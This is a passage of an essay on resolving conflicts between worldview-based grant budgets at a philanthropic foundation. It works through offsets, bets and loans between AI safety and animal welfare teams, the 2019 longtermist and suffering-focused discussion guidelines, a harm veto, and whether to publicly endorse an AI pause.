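With an offset, a team makes a harmful grant but also funds work that makes up for the harm. In the invented $100 million budget, the proportional split put $50 million into alignment, which the suffering-focused view scored at minus 200 points. To cancel the harm from its own spending, the total utilitarian side could put about $36 million of its $50 million into alignment and $14 million into research on preventing mass suffering. The suffering-focused view would then keep all 200 points from its own budget. But by the utilitarian side's own standards, its $50 million would be worth about 371 points instead of 500.

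The utilitarian side gets nothing in return for those 129 points. Offsets make more sense when each side harms the other, because each can then repair the harm it does. Alignment might affect animals enormously, but hen campaigns hardly affect whether AI is safe, so the animal team has no harmful work to offset.

Teams at one foundation share a name, and often donors and staff. If the foundation's AI grants outraged animal advocates, some of them might leave or criticise the foundation in public, which could hurt the AI team too. The AI team therefore has some reason to cooperate, but probably not enough to give up a quarter of what its money achieves, so a foundation that wants offsets would have to require them.

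An offset for animals could cost little compared with AI safety budgets. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. One per cent of that would be over $10 million, five times what the Falcon Fund hoped to raise for work on AI and animals. The right size for an offset depends on how much alignment harms animals, if at all.

Some people in the AI world already donate to animal work. Fortune (2026) reported that a campaign by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for FarmKind, a donation platform that opposes factory farming, had raised $2.3 million. Patel and Bollard also organised informal dinners about factory farming at AI companies, including OpenAI. These gifts show that an AI team might find donors willing to fund an offset, though they aren't offsets themselves because nobody has tied them to harm from AI.

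### Bets and loans

Two teams that disagree about how fast AI will advance can bet on it. Suppose a health team gives an AI team $10 million now, and the AI team agrees to pay back $20 million if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031. The health team thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't have arrived, so it expects to get back $16 million. The AI team thinks the chance is 40% and expects to pay back $8 million, so both teams expect to gain from the deal.

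But a foundation that lets its teams bet like this is funding both sides of a factual disagreement. If the teams pooled their evidence and agreed on a probability of 60%, both would expect a repayment of $12 million. The bet would then make sense for the AI team only if money is worth more to it now than later, or more in the outcomes where it doesn't have to repay. Open Philanthropy's proposed deal between longtermists and near-termists relied on the second reason.

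Individual donors have made deals of this kind. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but came to think that animal welfare was a better cause. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that the bet was a way to have more to give to animals. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Colbourn received €10,000 in 2024, intending it for the campaign group PauseAI, and owes €20,000 if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027.

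The bet works as a loan from animal welfare to AI safety. The optimist has to pay first, because nobody could collect after an extinction. Grilo wanted to get back at least what the money would have grown to at 5% a year over 3.67 years, which is about 1.2 times the original amount. Since Colbourn promised to double the money, the bet is worthwhile if Grilo can expect to get at least 60% of the €20,000. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a later, smaller bet with Colbourn on similar terms. Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

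A foundation could arrange the same thing between its own budgets. Suppose the animal team lends the AI team $10 million in return for $15 million in five years. If a dollar spent on AI safety does three units of good now but only one five years from now, the AI team gains 30 million units and gives up 15 million. If a dollar spent on animals does one unit now and 0.9 five years from now, the animal team gives up 10 million units and gets 13.5 million if the AI team repays. The animal team should therefore agree if it thinks repayment is more than about 74% likely.

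### How a loan can go wrong

The repayment may do less good than the lender expected. Grilo relied on Bollard's forecast that Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants would be almost as cost-effective in early 2028 as in 2024. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes a wave of AI money that could make this forecast wrong. If much of that money went to animals and a later dollar did only half a unit of good, the animal team in the example would lose even if the AI team repaid in full.

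The borrower may also keep borrowing. A commenter on Sempere's essay imagined an AI team that becomes more alarmed every year and borrows more each time, promising to repay when it is less worried. The separate budgets exist partly to protect animal work in case the AI team is badly wrong, so the size of the loan shouldn't depend on the team's own alarm. The commenter suggested that the AI team predict what would make it more or less alarmed, but admitted that this would take a lot of new work. In practice, the two teams might write down what they expect AI systems to be able to do by a certain date, and the AI team would start repaying if progress fell short.

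If AI progress stalls, the AI team's donors may leave just as the debt comes due. An honest team could also refuse to pay for moral reasons. If a new pandemic threatened millions of people, many catastrophe specialists would think it wrong to send $15 million to hen campaigns to keep an old promise.

A successful loan poses a different risk to the lender. Suppose the foundation gives away $100 million a year, 30% of it to animals. The loan pays for research that makes the case for AI safety more convincing, and the foundation responds by cutting the animals' share to 20%. The animal team gains $5 million on the loan but loses $10 million every year after. The team could ask for a guaranteed minimum share before lending, but the foundation would then have to ignore some of what it learned.

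Inside one foundation, the board can record a debt and make a team repay it. But the board also sets the budgets, so it can cancel the debt or close the team that is owed the money. A donor can also withdraw from causes at short notice, as Good Ventures did from some in 2024. Separate donors can at least sign a contract. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* offers one for deals like Colbourn's, although its author isn't a lawyer and was unsure how some variations would affect its enforceability.

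### An agreement in 2019

No large funder seems to have announced a loan or an offset between its worldview budgets. Open Philanthropy proposed deals between worldviews in 2018, but Coefficient Giving's current policy doesn't mention them.

The closest case is a grant of $1 million over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019 for the Effective Altruism Foundation, a suffering-focused group whose research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Open Philanthropy had been ambivalent about the foundation's work, which it thought could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches to longtermism that emphasise goals shared by different value systems.

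That year the two sides also wrote matching guidelines on how to discuss the far future. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked longtermists to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering. It also asked them to mention ways of improving the future besides preventing extinction and, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical harms. Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom and Ord were among those who endorsed it.

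The suffering-focused side made larger concessions. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked writers to minimise the risk that readers would contemplate causing human extinction. The guidelines recommended discussing practical ways to prevent suffering instead of how bad the future could be, including some of the best arguments against one's own views, and putting vivid descriptions of suffering in context. In return, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) expected joint research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior colleagues and better access to large donors. It thought many of the recommendations were worth following even without cooperation.

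In a discussion of *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, a commenter argued that the trade between longtermists and suffering-focused writers was asymmetric. In the commenter's view, longtermists had agreed to mention terrible futures, which they should worry about anyway, while suffering-focused writers had agreed to present arguments against their own position. The foundation replied that both guidance documents recommended discussing moral uncertainty and that balanced writing would persuade more people. Under both documents, honesty took priority when it conflicted with cooperation.

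Beckstead's guidelines were "not intended for publication", and the foundation released the documents only in December 2019, when it admitted that it should have done so sooner. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who criticised the guidelines, objected that the two sides seemed to have arranged them behind the scenes. He also asked whether Open Philanthropy had made the grant more likely, or larger, in exchange for them. Torges replied that he couldn't share further information. The foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in its cause, and gave this grant as an example. This suggests that the guidelines and the grant were connected, but doesn't show that one was a condition of the other.

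The agreement did avoid most of the problems with loans. Both sides delivered at about the same time, and each could read what the other published. The foundation planned to review the guidelines after a year and could drop them if they weren't working.

### A veto for severe harm

A foundation could split its budget among worldviews but give each worldview a veto over grants that do severe harm by its standards. It is hard to define "severe" without putting different worldviews on one scale. The foundation could compare the harm with the good that the affected worldview's own budget does. For example, it could rule that the grants from one worldview's budget may not undo more than half of the good that another's budget does.

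In the invented budget, the suffering-focused view's $20 million does 200 points of good by that view's standards, so alignment is allowed to do no more than 100 points of harm by the same standards. That limits alignment to $25 million. The table shows what happens if the other $25 million goes to security, and compares this with an offset that produces the same net result by the suffering-focused view's standards.

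| Rule | Alignment | Suffering prevention | Present harms | Security | Total points (utilitarian, present-people, suffering-focused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 520, 500, 0 |
| Split with limited veto | 25 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 345, 475, 175 |
| Split with offset | 37.5 | 32.5 | 30 | 0 | 408, 450, 175 |

Amounts are in millions of dollars. The utilitarian view loses 175 points under the veto but only about 112 under the offset, which benefits the suffering-focused view just as much. The veto scores higher on the present-people view, because that view assigns value to security but none to suffering prevention. If money can repair the harm, a foundation might do better to require repair than to forbid the grant.

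The limit has to apply to all alignment grants together, or the AI team could split one large harmful grant into many small ones. The limit also gives too much power to unlikely views. A suffering-focused view with 1% credence would have $1 million, enough for 10 points of good, and could limit alignment grants to $1.25 million. So the foundation would still need a credence cut-off, which brings back the problem of how to count views.

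Both sets of 2019 guidelines contain a much simpler veto. They rule out severe acts of violence that plainly violate common-sense ethics, whatever good they are supposed to do. This veto is narrow. In Beckstead's examples, it covers robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause, but not a charity director lying to donors, because lying isn't violent. People with very different moral views can agree on whether an act meets that description, so no team can widen its veto just by claiming to be badly harmed.

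A veto this narrow would almost never stop an AI safety grant, but one broad enough to stop alignment research would bring back the disagreements the split was meant to avoid. It could also block both sides when grants oppose each other. Someone who counts only living people might call a five-year pause severely harmful because hundreds of millions would die waiting, while a total utilitarian might say the same of any campaign that raises the risk of extinction.

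### Whether to back a pause in public

A foundation can give $55 million to one side of a dispute and $45 million to the other, but it can't divide a public endorsement of a pause in AI development this way. In Plant's terms, this is a case of indivisible resources and conflicting priorities. Dividing the budget among teams doesn't help, because the foundation's public position commits all of them.

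The team that gets its way could still compensate the other with money. Suppose supporters of a pause score a public endorsement at 10, opponents score it at −4, and each side can do two points of good, by its own standards, with $1 million. If the supporters pay the opponents $3 million, the supporters gain 10 − 6 = 4 points and the opponents gain −4 + 6 = 2. But if the opponents think a pause would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, the supporters can't afford a large enough payment.

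A foundation divided over a pause could probably support a weaker statement instead, such as the one staff from several AI companies made in July 2026. They called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and quoted a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. Teams that want a pause now would gain much less from this statement than from an endorsement of a pause.

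People who work for a foundation can also publish their own views. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that a legislated US moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing power would probably be good, even without progress on international enforcement. Readers may still mistake a co-founder's personal opinion for the funder's position.

A mixed rule that applies the unanimity screen to public positions but divides the grant budget among teams therefore has some appeal. A team that dislikes another team's grant can still spend its own share, but it has no similar way to offset a public statement that rejects its view. Screening statements also does less damage than screening grants, because blocking a statement leaves no money unspent. But silence isn't neutral, since a foundation that says nothing before legislators vote on a moratorium helps whichever side would win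 without its statement.

The rule also needs to cover grants that amount to public positions. People would see $10 million for a pause campaign as an endorsement, whatever the foundation said. The foundation could let each team fund research on how a pause would work, or on how much a delay would harm patients, and apply the screen only to campaigns for or against a pause. This would hurt pause campaigners more than their opponents, because AI development continues unless someone stops it.
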